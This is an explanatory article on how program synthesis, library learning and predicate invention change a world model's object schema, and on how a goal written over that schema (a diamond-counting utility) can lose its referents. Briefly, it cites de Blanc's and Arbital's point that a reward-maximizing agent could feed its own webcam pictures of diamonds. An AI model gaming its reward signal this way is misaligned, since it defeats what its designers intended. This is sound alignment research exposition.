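# Extending an Object Schema by Program Synthesis and Library Learning, and What Happens to the Goal

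## World models with typed objects and goals written over them

A world model is the part of an artificial agent that predicts what will happen next, given what the agent does. It is often a neural network, whose weights aren't labeled "table" or "door". A symbolic world model is instead a readable program that describes each situation as a collection of objects of various types and computes the next situation by explicit rules. Some learning systems write such programs from data and add to their vocabulary as they go. If a programmer wrote the agent's goal in the original vocabulary, a change of vocabulary may leave the goal unchanged, make it ambiguous, or leave it with nothing to apply to.

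A model's object schema is the list of object types, attributes and relations used to describe every state. A type is a kind of object, such as Atom, and determines which attributes objects of that type have and which relations they can enter. A state lists the objects present, the values of their attributes and the relations that hold between them. Transition rules take a state and an action and return the next state, or a probability distribution over next states.

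Much of the literature says "ontology" where "schema" would do. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, warns that philosophers use "ontology" for the study of the nature of reality, while computer scientists use it for the way a particular system represents reality. The work on goals uses the computer scientists' sense. Such a representation is partly a matter of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* points out that different practitioners may list different symbols and define them differently, and that they have to state the meanings mathematically for a machine because it has no human experience to draw on.

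In this setting, a goal is a function of the model's states. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, assumes that goals are utility functions U: S → ℝ, which assign a number to each state in S, the set of possible states in the agent's ontology. A simpler goal is a formula that is true of some states and false of others. To choose an action, the agent runs the transition rules forward, applies U to the predicted states and takes the action with the highest expected value. U's only input is the model's description of the world, in the model's terms.

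### The running example

Here is a small schema and a goal written over it.

```
type Atom
attribute element(Atom): a whole number
relation bonded(Atom, Atom)

goal(s) = the number of atoms a in state s such that
          element(a) = 6, and
          a is bonded to exactly four other atoms of element 6
```

Element 6 is carbon, and the goal is an attempt to express "make diamond". The example is adapted from *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a website that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started to explain problems in AI safety. The page describes a hypothetical model that represents a carbon atom as a token of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is covalently bonded to. The version above stores the 6 as an attribute instead, so that carbon and hydrogen are both Atoms.

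Suppose a state contains a single molecule of neopentane: five carbon atoms, twelve hydrogen atoms and sixteen bonds. The goal returns 1, because only the central carbon is bonded to four other carbons. Each outer carbon is bonded to one carbon and three hydrogens. Neopentane is a gas at room temperature and contains no diamond, so the definition is slightly wider than its author intended. The error is mild because nearly every atom inside a diamond counts, compared with one carbon in five in neopentane, so an agent that maximized the count would do far better with diamond.

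*Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) poses the problem of specifying an agent that would create as much diamond as possible if it ran on an unphysically large computer. Yudkowsky chose diamond because it seemed like an easy case. The definition is precise. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, and the utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time (strictly, the Minkowskian interval, which is relativity's measure of separation between events) that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four others. If nobody can write the program even so, the failure cannot be due to a lack of computing power or to the complexity of human values, since the goal has nothing to do with happiness or fairness.

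A goal defined over sensor readings instead of atoms would survive any change of schema, because the format of the agent's sensors never changes, but de Blanc rejects this option. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter that always tries to maximize the values arriving in its reward channel. He argues that the people who build an agent care about its effects on the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those. Arbital makes the same point about diamonds, noting that an agent that wants pictures of diamonds on its webcam can arrange for the webcam to receive pictures.

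AIXI's hypotheses about the world are arbitrary programs that predict sensor readings well, and there is no general rule for translating an arbitrary program into a statement about carbon. If the program is written over typed objects such as Atoms, we can look for carbon among the Atoms. But the goal then depends on the schema not changing.

### Why a learner changes its schema

The schema may change for two reasons. The first is that some failed predictions can't be repaired by any rule in the old vocabulary. Natural uranium is mostly a mixture of two isotopes, with half-lives of about 700 million and 4.5 billion years. In the schema above both are Atoms with element 92, and if their bonds match as well, no transition rule over `element` and `bonded` can tell them apart. The learner can use an averaged decay rate, which will be wrong for enriched samples, or it can postulate something inside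 the atom. The second reason is that program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that fits given data, slows down steeply as the program gets longer. With 20 symbols to choose from, there are 20¹² strings of twelve symbols, about four quadrillion. If the learner names a recurring fragment, and the program it needs then takes six symbols out of 21, there are only about 86 million. (Most of those strings are not valid programs, and real systems search more cleverly than this, but the exponential growth is still the main difficulty.) Arbital expects changes made for efficiency to come first, because an agent is likely to find a better way to represent diamonds long before it discovers anything new about what they are made of.

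### Four edits

In the mildest case, the learner stores the recurring fragment "how many atoms of element 6 have a bond to this atom" as a named function, `carbon_neighbours(a)`. The program-synthesis system DreamCoder makes this kind of addition. The goal can now be written as "count the atoms with element 6 and four carbon neighbours", and it returns the same number as before on every state.

The learner can also invent a predicate, which is a true-or-false property of objects or relation between them. For example, it might add `open(a)`, which is true when atom `a` can take another bond, so that a planner can check whether an attempt at bonding will work. The goal doesn't mention `open`, and the goal's value in a given state doesn't depend on it.

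A larger edit adds a Nucleus type with the attributes `protons` and `neutrons`, and a relation that links each nucleus to its atom. Atoms keep their elements and bonds. The description of each state gets longer, but the goal still counts the same things.

Finally, suppose the learner finds that it can predict everything from nuclei and electrons, and removes Atom, along with `element` and `bonded`, which no longer have anything to describe. What happens to the goal then depends on how its code happens to be written. The program may stop with an error, or it may search for Atoms, find none and return 0 for every state. An error would be preferable because someone would notice it. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a case where nobody is alerted. Programmers hard-code a tool that finds the atoms in the system's initial model. When the system moves to a nuclear model, the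 tool finds no carbon, and the system becomes indifferent between all the outcomes that its best hypothesis allows.

A schema change is an extension if it keeps every old symbol with its old meaning and adds new ones, and a revision if it splits, merges, redefines or removes old symbols. Naming `carbon_neighbours`, inventing `open` and adding Nucleus are extensions, while removing Atom is a revision. After an extension, deleting everything that only the new symbols describe from a new state s′ leaves an old state, r(s′). The goal on the new states is then U(r(s′)), without any further decision. After a revision, deletion is not enough. For example, if the new model has nuclei and electrons but no Atoms, deleting the nuclei and electrons leaves nothing to count.

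The size of the change is a poor guide to its kind. Suppose the learner adds Nucleus, keeps Atom, and redefines `element(a)` as the number of protons in the nucleus of a. This is a revision, even though no symbol has disappeared and the new values may agree with the old ones on every atom the learner has seen. `element` used to be a primitive, a symbol with no definition in terms of others, and its value now depends on how many protons the model assigns to the nucleus.

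### Ontology identification and rebinding

To use the old goal after a revision, someone or something has to supply a bridge, a stated rule that connects descriptions in the old schema with descriptions in the new one. In the running example, the bridge might be that an Atom of element 6 is a nucleus with six protons together with its electrons, and that two atoms are bonded when they share electrons in a covalent bond. Rebinding means using the bridge to redefine the goal's terms in the new schema and then evaluating the goal there. Arbital describes the same step as common sense. An agent that wanted diamonds would react to the evidence for nuclear physics by deciding that carbon atoms are "really" nuclei with six protons, and would continue to pursue diamonds.

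Arbital calls the problem of producing that behaviour by a general rule "utility rebinding", and writes that "we don't yet have any candidate formulas for utility rebinding, period." Pärnpuu's 2016 thesis relies on the page, so the remark is about a decade old. It was slightly too strong even then, since de Blanc had proposed a way of mapping new states back to old ones, though he called his method ad hoc and defined it only for a certain class of models. Even with the physics right, someone has to decide whether carbon-14, with its two extra neutrons, counts as carbon for the purposes of the goal.

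Ontology identification is the wider problem of tying a goal to an agent's world model when nobody knows what form the model will eventually take. Arbital divides the difficulty in two. Under "unknown substrate", the programmers do not know what the world is ultimately made of. They can describe a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons, but then they have to say what a proton is, and there may be something beneath quarks. Under "unknown representation", they know what diamond is but cannot find it in the agent's model. A hand-written symbolic schema removes the unknown representation when the agent starts, because the programmers wrote the type Atom themselves, but the problem can return as soon as the learner starts rewriting the schema.

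A commenter on the Arbital page argued that this difficulty looks like an artifact of the diamond example, which is so simple that it tempts people to specify a model of the world by hand and point at the diamond in it. On this view, serious proposals would define the goal less directly. The process that taught the agent what a "programmer" is under its old physics could teach it again under the new physics, or the agent's beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust along with its beliefs about physics. The commenter granted that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world.

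The objection has force against Arbital's framing, and the people who work on the problem concede part of it. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls training labels stated in terms of the world model a brittle solution if the model's ontology is liable to change, and suggests labeling observations instead. An agent that learned its goal from labeled observations would still have to find what Soares calls "the referents of the labels in the training data", meaning the objects in its model that the labels are about, by a method that survives changes in the model. In 2015 he thought this approach needed new ideas before anyone could formalize it. The objection is weaker against goals written over a symbolic schema, because such goals do point at types in a hand-built model.

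### Same definition, same reference

A goal term is a symbol of the schema that occurs in the goal's definition; here the goal terms are Atom, `element` and `bonded`. A change in the ontology can affect these terms in two ways, which the literature tends to conflate. De Blanc worries that the original goal may not be well-defined in the new ontology. Pärnpuu wants the change to leave the goal's effect in the world as it was. De Blanc's condition is about the definition, so one can check it from the program alone, by testing whether U still returns a determinate value on every state, and the same value as before wherever the old and new states correspond. Checking Pärnpuu's condition takes more than the program, because it depends on goal reference, meaning the things in the world that a goal term picks out.

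A goal's wording can stay the same while the things it refers to change, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose the agent gets its Atoms from an instrument that scans a sample and records a token for each atom it detects. A technician recalibrates the instrument, and silicon is now recorded as element 6. The schema and the wording of the goal are unchanged, but the agent starts making silicon crystals. Arbital's thought experiment of an agent that can only conceive of worlds made of indivisible atoms is a more extreme case of an intact definition that no longer matches the world. Conversely, a learner that removes Atom and adopts a good bridge has discarded every term the goal was written in, but it may still count the same lumps of carbon.

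People seem to keep track of objects without trying, even when their theory of what those objects are made of changes. *Towards building blocks of ontologies*, by Daniel C, treats ontology identification as a bottleneck for a wide variety of alignment problems. Its dialogue gives the example of someone who believes that chairs are made of atoms, then learns that they are made of quantum fields, and does not lose track of the chairs. The dialogue proposes that the concept of a chair should hold only the information that many different theories about chairs share. `Atom`, `element` and `bonded` do not meet that standard for diamond, because they commit the goal to one theory of what diamond is made of.

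## How library learning adds new functions

A library is the set of named program parts a learner can reuse. Library learning adds parts to it, usually because they shorten programs the learner has already found. This preference for short programs comes from Bayesian program learning. In the running example, the learner stored one fragment of its programs as `carbon_neighbours(a)`, but it could have stored any of many others.

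### Short programs as probable programs

Bayesian program learning treats each candidate program ρ as a hypothesis about some data x, and ranks the candidates by Bayes' rule:

```
P[ρ | x]  is proportional to  P[x | ρ] · P[ρ]
```

The likelihood P[x | ρ] is the probability that the program would produce the data. For a deterministic program and a list of input-output examples, it is 1 if the program gets every example right and 0 otherwise. The prior P[ρ] is the program's probability before the learner sees any data, and it favors short programs. For example, if a program is a string of symbols picked at random from a vocabulary of 20, each additional symbol divides its prior by 20. The learner searches for the program with the highest product of likelihood and prior. When the likelihood can only be 0 or 1, that is the shortest program that fits the examples.

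In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described learning as a search over programs. The name "Bayesian program learning" comes from a 2015 model of handwritten characters by Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum. Their model represents a character as a small probabilistic program that draws pen strokes. It infers the program from a single example and can run it again to draw the character slightly differently. The three researchers decided in advance what form these programs could take.

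### DreamCoder's cycle

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that learns the vocabulary as well as the programs. The prior becomes P[ρ | L], where L is the current library, so a program is probable if it is short when written with the functions in L. Given a set of tasks X, DreamCoder repeats three updates:

```
Wake:         for each task x in X,
              ρ_x = the ρ that maximizes P[x | ρ] · P[ρ | L]

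Abstraction:  L = the library that maximizes
              P[L] · (product over x of max P[x | ρ] · P[ρ | L]),
              where ρ ranges over the refactorings of ρ_x

Dreaming:     train Q(ρ | x) to approximate P[ρ | x, L]
```

In the wake phase, DreamCoder keeps the library fixed and searches for programs that solve the tasks. A neural network, Q, estimates from a task's examples which programs are likely to solve it. DreamCoder tests candidates in decreasing order of Q's estimate and keeps the five most probable solutions to each task.

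In the abstraction phase, the system keeps the solutions and changes the library. P[L] is a prior that favors short libraries, so a new function is added only if it makes the solutions probable enough to outweigh the penalty for a longer library. The system may first refactor a solution, which means rewriting it as a different program that computes the same thing. It adds the function that raises the whole product most, and repeats this until no addition raises the product further.

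In the dreaming phase, DreamCoder trains Q. Half of the training examples are tasks it solved in the waking phase. For the other half, it assembles random programs from the library, runs them to produce made-up tasks, and solves those tasks with its usual search. It needs the made-up tasks because a typical training set holds only 100 to 200 real ones, too few to train a large neural network.

A footnote in the paper explains why the system needs both the library and the network. The difficulty of the search is roughly breadth to the power of depth, where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of plausible functions at each point in it. A new library function reduces the depth but adds an option at every point. The network then reduces the breadth by ruling out most options for a given task.

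### When a function is worth storing

Taking negative logarithms turns the abstraction update into minimizing −log P[L] plus, for each task, the smallest available value of −log(P[x | ρ] · P[ρ | L]). The negative logarithm of a probability can serve as a code length, so the learner follows the principle of minimum description length by minimizing the length of the library plus the length of the programs written with it.

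Counting symbols gives a rough version of the calculation. Suppose a fragment of 7 symbols occurs three times in the learner's programs. Writing it out each time takes 21 symbols, while storing it once and calling it by a one-symbol name takes 7 + 3 = 10. If the fragment occurs only once, storing it takes 7 + 1 = 8 symbols instead of 7, so the learner should not store it. In general, n copies of a k-symbol fragment take n·k symbols written out and k + n symbols if the fragment is stored. A two-symbol fragment that occurs twice takes 4 symbols either way.

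Real functions usually take arguments, which make the calls longer. Every call to `carbon_neighbours` needs an atom as its argument, so three calls take 6 symbols and the total is 13. Each new name also makes all the programs that don't use it slightly longer, because picking one symbol out of 20 takes 4.32 bits and picking one out of 21 takes 4.39.

### Refactoring

Two programs can do nearly the same thing without having a useful fragment in common. Ellis and colleagues give the example of doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number in a list. In a language with little more than recursion and basic list operations, the solutions look something like this:

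```
double(xs) = if empty(xs) then []
             else cons(first(xs) + first(xs), double(rest(xs)))

lower(xs)  = if empty(xs) then []
             else cons(first(xs) - 1, lower(rest(xs)))
```

Here `cons` puts an item at the front of a list. Both programs walk through the list and change each item, but the part that differs sits in the middle of the part that is the same, so a learner that only looks for repeated pieces of text will miss the loop. Moving the difference out into an argument f exposes it:

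```
map(f, xs) = if empty(xs) then []
             else cons(f(first(xs)), map(f, rest(xs)))

double(xs) = map(z -> z + z, xs)
lower(xs)  = map(z -> z - 1, xs)
```

`map` is one of the standard functions of modern functional programming, and DreamCoder found it in this way.

There are infinitely many ways to rewrite a program, so DreamCoder considers only those that a few steps of evaluation, such as substituting an argument into a function's body, would turn back into the original. Ellis and colleagues set the limit at three steps, which still leaves about 10¹⁴ refactorings of the example above. DreamCoder avoids listing them by storing alternatives for parts of a program instead of whole programs. If an expression had 14 places with ten alternatives at each, for instance, there would be 10¹⁴ complete versions but only 140 alternatives to store. The data structure also stores any shared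 subexpression once. It holds the 10¹⁴ refactorings in about a million nodes, which DreamCoder computes in minutes, whereas going through the refactorings one at a time would take centuries. The structure grows only polynomially with the length of the program but exponentially with the number of evaluation steps, so the limit has to stay low.

### What DreamCoder learned

The results are from 2020, before language models could write most short programs on request. On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 program-synthesis competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before any learning, with ten minutes per problem. After training on 128 other editing tasks, it solved 79.6%, and the average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. Under the competition's limits of an hour and eight processors per problem, it solved 84.3%, compared with 82.4% for the best entrant. DreamCoder did not use the hand-made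 primitives that the competition supplied for each problem.

Functions in the library call functions learned earlier. In the list-processing domain, DreamCoder first learned `filter`, then used it to find the maximum of a list, then used that to find the nth largest element, and then sorted lists by taking the nth largest for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The sorting program makes five function calls. The same program written in the original primitives makes 32, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it. Versions of DreamCoder without the library or without the network solved fewer held-out tasks, as did versions that stored whole solutions without compressing them.

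Another experiment tested DreamCoder on 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from exam "cheat sheets", presented as numerical examples. The system started with arithmetic and a few functions for processing sequences, such as `map`, and after eight cycles had learned 93% of the laws and identities. Along the way it defined vector sums, inner products and norms, and a general inverse-square law that it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electrostatic force. Ellis and colleagues also gave the system 20 introductory programming exercises and a minimal set of primitives from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp. It solved all 20 and rebuilt much of the standard repertoire of list functions, including `map`, `fold` and `zip`. The Lisp experiment took about five days on 64 processors.

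Throughout the physics experiment, DreamCoder represented vectors, including forces, as lists of numbers and did not add a new type for them. Every function it learns has a type built from the base types it had at the start. An inner product, for example, takes two lists of numbers and returns a number. Nothing in the language distinguishes a force from a velocity or from a list of three prices. Similarly, when Ellis and colleagues write that in a drawing domain the system "learned the basic types of objects in its visual world", they mean that it learned routines for drawing polygons, circles and spirals. A learner of this kind could add `carbon_neighbours` to the running example but could not add Nucleus, which requires a method that synthesizes object classes. Because a new function only abbreviates what the learner could already write, a goal written in the old symbols keeps its definition.

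### Compression over descriptions of events

DreamCoder's tasks were mostly about lists, strings and drawings. Balogh (2026), in *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?*, applied the same wake-sleep idea to something closer to a world model. A state is a set of triples such as (John, has, book), and an event is a pair of states, before and after. The learner starts with four generic operators, which add a triple, remove one, replace a value, or move a property from one entity to another. It explains each event as a short sequence of operators and then looks for new operators that would make the explanations cheaper. Its rule for the saving is the symbol count in general form:

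```
saving = n · c_old − (c_lib + n · c_new)
```

Here n is the number of uses, c_old and c_new are the costs per use before and after adding the new operator, and c_lib is the cost of storing it. For "John gave Mary the book", the generic move operator takes 5 units, 1 to select the operator and 4 to fill in its slots (John, Mary, has, book). A specialized version with `has` built in takes 4 units because it has only three slots to fill. Storing it takes 5 units, and 110 events in the data use it, so the net saving is 105 units. The learner can also merge operators that often occur together. "John mailed Mary the book" involves a change of possession and a change of location, which take 10 units as separate operators and 6 as a single one.

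Balogh presents the results as a rediscovery of the primitives that the AI researcher Roger Schank proposed by hand in 1972, such as transfer of possession and physical movement. This is unsurprising on the synthetic data, because the templates that generated the events follow Schank's categories. Events from ATOMIC, a crowd-sourced collection of everyday inferences, are a better test. The most-used operators there change what a person wants, feels or is like, and Schank's list has none of these. But the relations `wants` and `feels` were already in the data, since Balogh's conversion program writes them whenever ATOMIC has an entry in the corresponding field. Compression only selected which existing relations got their own operators. The learned library also barely improved compression on 400 ATOMIC events that the learner had not seen, using 29.6 bits per event compared with 29.7 for the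 four generic operators.

### Faster ways to find shared parts

DreamCoder's enormous sets of refactorings take a lot of computation to build, and much of the later work is on finding the shared parts more efficiently. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) describes three later systems, all from 2023. Stitch works from the top down, starting with very general patterns and making them more specific. babble combines an e-graph, a data structure that stores many equal expressions together, with anti-unification, which finds the pattern that two expressions share and puts variables where they differ. LILO uses a large language model to propose programs. According to *VeriBase* (2026), a system that builds libraries of code together with theorems about the code, LILO also relies on Stitch for compression and documents the functions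 automatically.

babble's e-graphs allow it to use facts about the domain. As *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) puts it, they address library learning "with respect to equational theories". If the learner has the equation a + b = b + a, for example, it can recognize `x + 1` and `1 + x` as instances of one pattern, which a comparison of the symbols alone would miss.

*ReLay* (2026), a system for designing analog circuits, includes an explicit algorithm for top-down search. The algorithm starts with the most general pattern for each kind of function call, which has a hole in place of every argument. It then decides what to do with one hole at a time, either making it a parameter of the new function or filling it with a value that occurs there in at least three programs. For each partial pattern, it computes an upper limit on the number of tokens that any completion could save.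 If that limit is no higher than the saving from the best complete pattern so far, it discards the partial pattern and all its completions. After finding the best function, it rewrites the programs to use that function and searches again, so that later functions can build on earlier ones.

Pruning of this kind helps in practice, but the underlying problem remains hard. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, prove that finding even the single best function to store is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every case. They also question whether compressing past programs is the right aim. They measure a library's usefulness by multiplying the size of each stored function by the number of programs it occurs in, then adding up the results. DreamCoder and Stitch compute such a measure over the programs found so far. Hernandez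 Cano, Zareski and colleagues propose maximizing its expected value over the programs the learner will need, including future ones.

Hernandez Cano and colleagues tested which aim fits people better by asking 60 participants to build patterns on a grid from simple shapes, with the option of saving any intermediate pattern for later. For half of the participants, new targets extended earlier ones, so compressing past solutions was a good strategy. For the other half, each group of four consecutive targets shared a hidden component, and using that component was always at least as short as building one target from another. Hernandez Cano and colleagues report that people's choices reflected the structure of the sequence in a way that neither compression of past solutions nor a language model could reproduce. The study tested people, but it points to a limitation of the algorithms, whose libraries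 are shaped by past tasks and may not suit future ones.

All these methods keep the base language and add to it. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* also studies a problem in which the synthesized language may be less expressive than the base language. A given goal might be impossible to write in such a language, so a learner that adopted it and discarded the base language would be making a revision.

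### Language models that write libraries

Language models made library learning possible in ordinary programming languages. Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, built Librarian, which groups similar Python programs and has a language model propose several joint refactorings of each group. It discards any proposal that fails more unit tests than the original code, then keeps the one with the shortest description length. This length is the negative log probability that a language model assigns to the library, plus that of the programs given the library. On collections of 30 solutions to programming-contest problems, Librarian reduced the description length by 47%, and the rewritten programs passed slightly more tests than the originals.

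Librarian's libraries had about ten functions per collection, and programs called each function about five times on average, but 38% of the functions were used only once. By the symbol count above, a function used once never reduces the total. Librarian can still keep one because it ranks whole refactorings, so it may choose a refactoring for its other functions, and because code may be more predictable to a language model after a well-named helper.

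Kovačič and colleagues also tested whether the libraries help with new problems, by adding Librarian's sampling and ranking to an earlier system called ReGAL. With the same language model, the success rate rose from 49% to 70% on held-out drawing tasks and from 90% to 95% on date-manipulation tasks. They describe both kinds of task as highly simple. When coding agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini refactored whole repositories, they mostly made the code worse. The refactored small repositories had about two to nine times the description length of the originals, and Claude Code sometimes wrote a library, imported it, and then rewrote the same code instead of calling it. Those are early-2025 models, so the failures may be out of date.

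### Whether anything reuses the functions

DreamCoder stores a fragment only if it helps to compress existing solutions, so some reuse is part of the method. Systems built on language models often store a helper as soon as they write it, before any sign that a second task will need it. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked what happened to such helpers in two systems with reported gains in mathematics.

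One system, LEGO-Prover, collects lemmas while it writes formal proofs. It learned over 20,000 lemmas, and about 6% of them appeared in the prompts that led to the final proofs. Only one lemma appeared word for word in more than one solution, and it appeared in two. The other system, TroVE, writes Python programs to answer questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. On 3,201 questions it ended up with 15 learned functions. Only two of them, tests for perfect squares and for primes, were reused in correct answers, three times in total. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues stopped TroVE from importing functions, its accuracy rose in three of the four subject areas tested.

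Later tests suggest that the reported gains came from extra computation rather than reuse. TroVE samples 15 programs per question and chooses an answer by vote. When Sesterhenn and colleagues gave a baseline with no library the same number of samples, its accuracy rose from the published 12% to 24%. TroVE scored 22% in their reproduction and 25% after they corrected an error in how it selected answers. The one-point difference was not statistically significant.

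Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, made a similar comparison for LEGO-Prover, using cost as a proxy for computation. Each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about 6 times as much as an attempt by a simpler prover, or 14 times with the model o3-mini. In one comparison using GPT-4o, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of the problems and the simpler prover 23.1% when each had 50 attempts. At equal cost, LEGO-Prover solved only 23.8%, and the remaining difference was well within the variation between runs. They also looked for looser reuse, in which the model adapts an old lemma instead of copying it. They found lemmas that influenced the solution to one problem in this way, but no sign that the same lemma helped with two.

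I don't think these results show that library learning is hopeless, and neither do their critics' own caveats.

Berlot-Attwell is an author of all three papers, and the models in them are weak by the standards of late 2026. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also suspected in 2024 that MATH was a bad place to look for reuse, since its questions are diverse and Python's standard libraries already cover most of what the questions have in common. DreamCoder started with almost no built-in functions, so learning one like `filter` made a large difference to the programs it could find. A language model that already knows Python's mathematics packages has much less to gain from a function that tests for primes.

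Reuse is easier to find where tasks have parts in common. *SkillCraft* (2026) is a benchmark of 126 tasks with recurring substructures. Agents that saved and reused sequences of tool calls on these tasks cut their token use by up to 80% without losing accuracy. Skills built from other skills were less reliable because errors accumulated across levels. High reuse does not prove that reuse helps, however. *LAGO* (2026), a system in which language-model agents retrieve stored subtask specifications, took 79% to 86% of its specifications from its library, but according to the paper, this measures retrieval and not the causal value of the retrieved specifications.

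The best-controlled recent evidence comes from robotics. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write control programs for simulated robots, with and without a library built from earlier tasks, and gave both versions the same development time. The library raised success rates by an average of 12 percentage points where a model succeeded 30% to 80% of the time without it, compared with 3 points below that range and 0.9 above it. In one case, the program written without the library failed all ten tests of putting a banana and a Rubik's cube in a bowl, because the gripper's fingers landed on top of the banana. The program written with the library called a function from an earlier banana task to locate the fruit's long axis, and succeeded on all ten.

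These libraries contain written notes as well as code, so the gains do not measure the value of new functions alone. The gains also depend on the library's contents. On the hardest set of tasks, GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9% with no library, 42.4% with its own library and 60.6% with one from another model.

Functions that nothing calls still take up space, and several systems delete them. *DreamProver* (2026), which acknowledges the criticism of LEGO-Prover, merges and prunes its lemmas as it runs. If a goal calls a learned function, the learner can safely delete the function after replacing the call with the function's definition. It can't do this for a primitive, which has no definition. In Balogh's synthetic experiment, no program still used the four original operators after learning, so a pruning rule that counted uses in programs but not in the goal could remove a primitive that the goal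 still uses.

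## How planning agents invent new predicates

A planning agent can predict the result of an action only from the facts its vocabulary can express. Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ExoPredicator*, trained a simulated robot to water potted plants, which grow only if the jug and the pot are the same color. The robot starts with predicates such as `Holding(robot, jug)` and `JugAboveCup(jug, cup)`, but none about color. Suppose it pours from a red jug, first over a red pot and then over a blue one. Like the two uranium isotopes in the Atom schema, the two states have the same description, but only the plant in the red pot grows. During training the robot added the predicate `ColorMatches(jug, cup)`, and its rule for growth requires it to be true.

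A predicate in these systems has a name, a list of argument types and a test. The test takes the raw state x, which might be a camera image or a list of object features, and returns true or false for the objects in question. The planner works only with the abstract state:

```
α(x) = the set of facts ψ(o1, ..., on) whose tests return true in x
```

If α maps states x₁ and x₂ to the same abstract state, but an action succeeds in x₁ and fails in x₂, the planner needs a new predicate whose value differs between them.

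Robots that work this way often use bilevel planning. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this as planning in a symbolic space and a continuous space together. The upper level searches for a sequence of actions, such as picking up a toy and placing it in a box. Each action has an operator, which lists the action's preconditions and the facts it makes true or false. The lower level then chooses continuous values, such as where to grip the toy. If it can't find values that work, the upper level continues its search.

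### Inventing predicates from rule templates

Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention*, describe an agent that invents predicates while it acts, using logic alone. A state S is a set of facts, and the agent's rules add a set of facts A and remove a set D at each step:

```
S_next = (S without D) together with A
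```

Facts that no rule mentions stay as they were. After each step, the agent compares the changes it predicted with the changes it observed. If a rule predicted a change that didn't happen, the agent deletes the rule. If something changed and no rule predicted it, the agent searches for a rule that would explain the change.

To keep this search manageable, the user supplies templates, called metarules, that determine the shape of a rule and leave its predicates blank. Two of them are:

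```
chain:       P(X, Y) if Q(X, Z) and R(Z, Y)
absorption:  P(X, Y) if Q(X, Y) and R(Y)
```

The agent substitutes the unexplained change for P and looks for predicates that fit Q and R in the current state. If nothing fits one of them, the agent puts a new predicate there and applies the templates again to define it, up to a maximum depth. If an equivalent predicate already exists, the agent reuses it.

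Crespo-Fernández and colleagues tested the method on Lava Crossing, a grid-world task in which stepping into lava kills the agent. They interpret one invented predicate, p2, as "moving" and another, p5, as "moving into lava". A simplified definition of p5, p5(X, Y) if p2(X, Y) and lava(Y), could be an instance of the absorption template. The agent also used p2 in its rule for ordinary movement. By step 23 it had 43 clauses, of which 28 defined invented predicates, 13 added facts and 2 removed them. It failed in its first episode and reached the goal in its second. PPO, a standard neural reinforcement-learning method, took about 129 episodes to succeed for the first time, even with pre-trained vision weights.

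The comparison favors the symbolic agent, which started with hand-written relations such as adjacency, and Crespo-Fernández and colleagues expected a logic-based learner to win on a grid. The task is also deterministic and fully observable, so a single wrong prediction refutes a rule. In a noisy environment, deleting a rule after one wrong prediction would remove rules that are nearly always right. Some of the 43 clauses may also be wrong, since the agent keeps any rule it has not yet disproved.

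A more basic limit is that every invented predicate is defined in terms of older ones. Two states with the same original facts therefore have the same invented facts, so this agent could not have discovered `ColorMatches` unless its user had already given it predicates for color. Inventing p5 gives the agent a condition that one template could not express in a single rule. DreamCoder gains something similar when it names a function, but it names functions to compress programs that already work, while this agent invents predicates because a prediction failed. Users also assign types to the original predicates by hand, and invented predicates inherit their types from the predicates in their definitions. The types shrink the search by ruling out senseless combinations, but they also prevent the agent from postulating a new kind of object.

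### Proposals from foundation models

A predicate that separates states with identical descriptions needs a test that reads the raw data. In a 2023 method for bilevel planning, Tom Silver and colleagues built such tests from a fixed grammar. Wang and colleagues argue that such grammars only suit simple states with explicit relations. They tried the method in three domains and report that it produced no effective predicates. Later systems get candidate predicates from foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad collections of text or images.

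*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) asks for a new predicate when the robot's records show that one is missing. The robot starts with a set of skills and no predicates, but it can observe whether each attempt at a skill succeeds. SkillWrapper looks for a successful attempt and a failed attempt at the same skill where the current model predicts success for both. It then shows GPT-5 the pair and asks for a predicate that distinguishes them. GPT-5 replies with a label in words, and later judges from images whether the label applies.

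SkillWrapper also requests a new predicate when a success and a failure produce the same change in the abstract state, because the existing predicates cannot express what the skill achieved. Yang and colleagues found that missing preconditions prompted most inventions. A skill's effect usually needs a predicate only if another skill depends on it. Spreading peanut butter was an exception because no later skill required it, yet the system could not have represented the task without the check on effects.

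In ExoPredicator, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads one or two recorded demonstrations, proposes concepts that might matter, and writes each one as a short Python function. In these experiments, the functions read object features from the simulator, not images. ExoPredicator also learns rules for changes that happen without further action by the robot, such as a jug filling under a tap, and how long those changes take.

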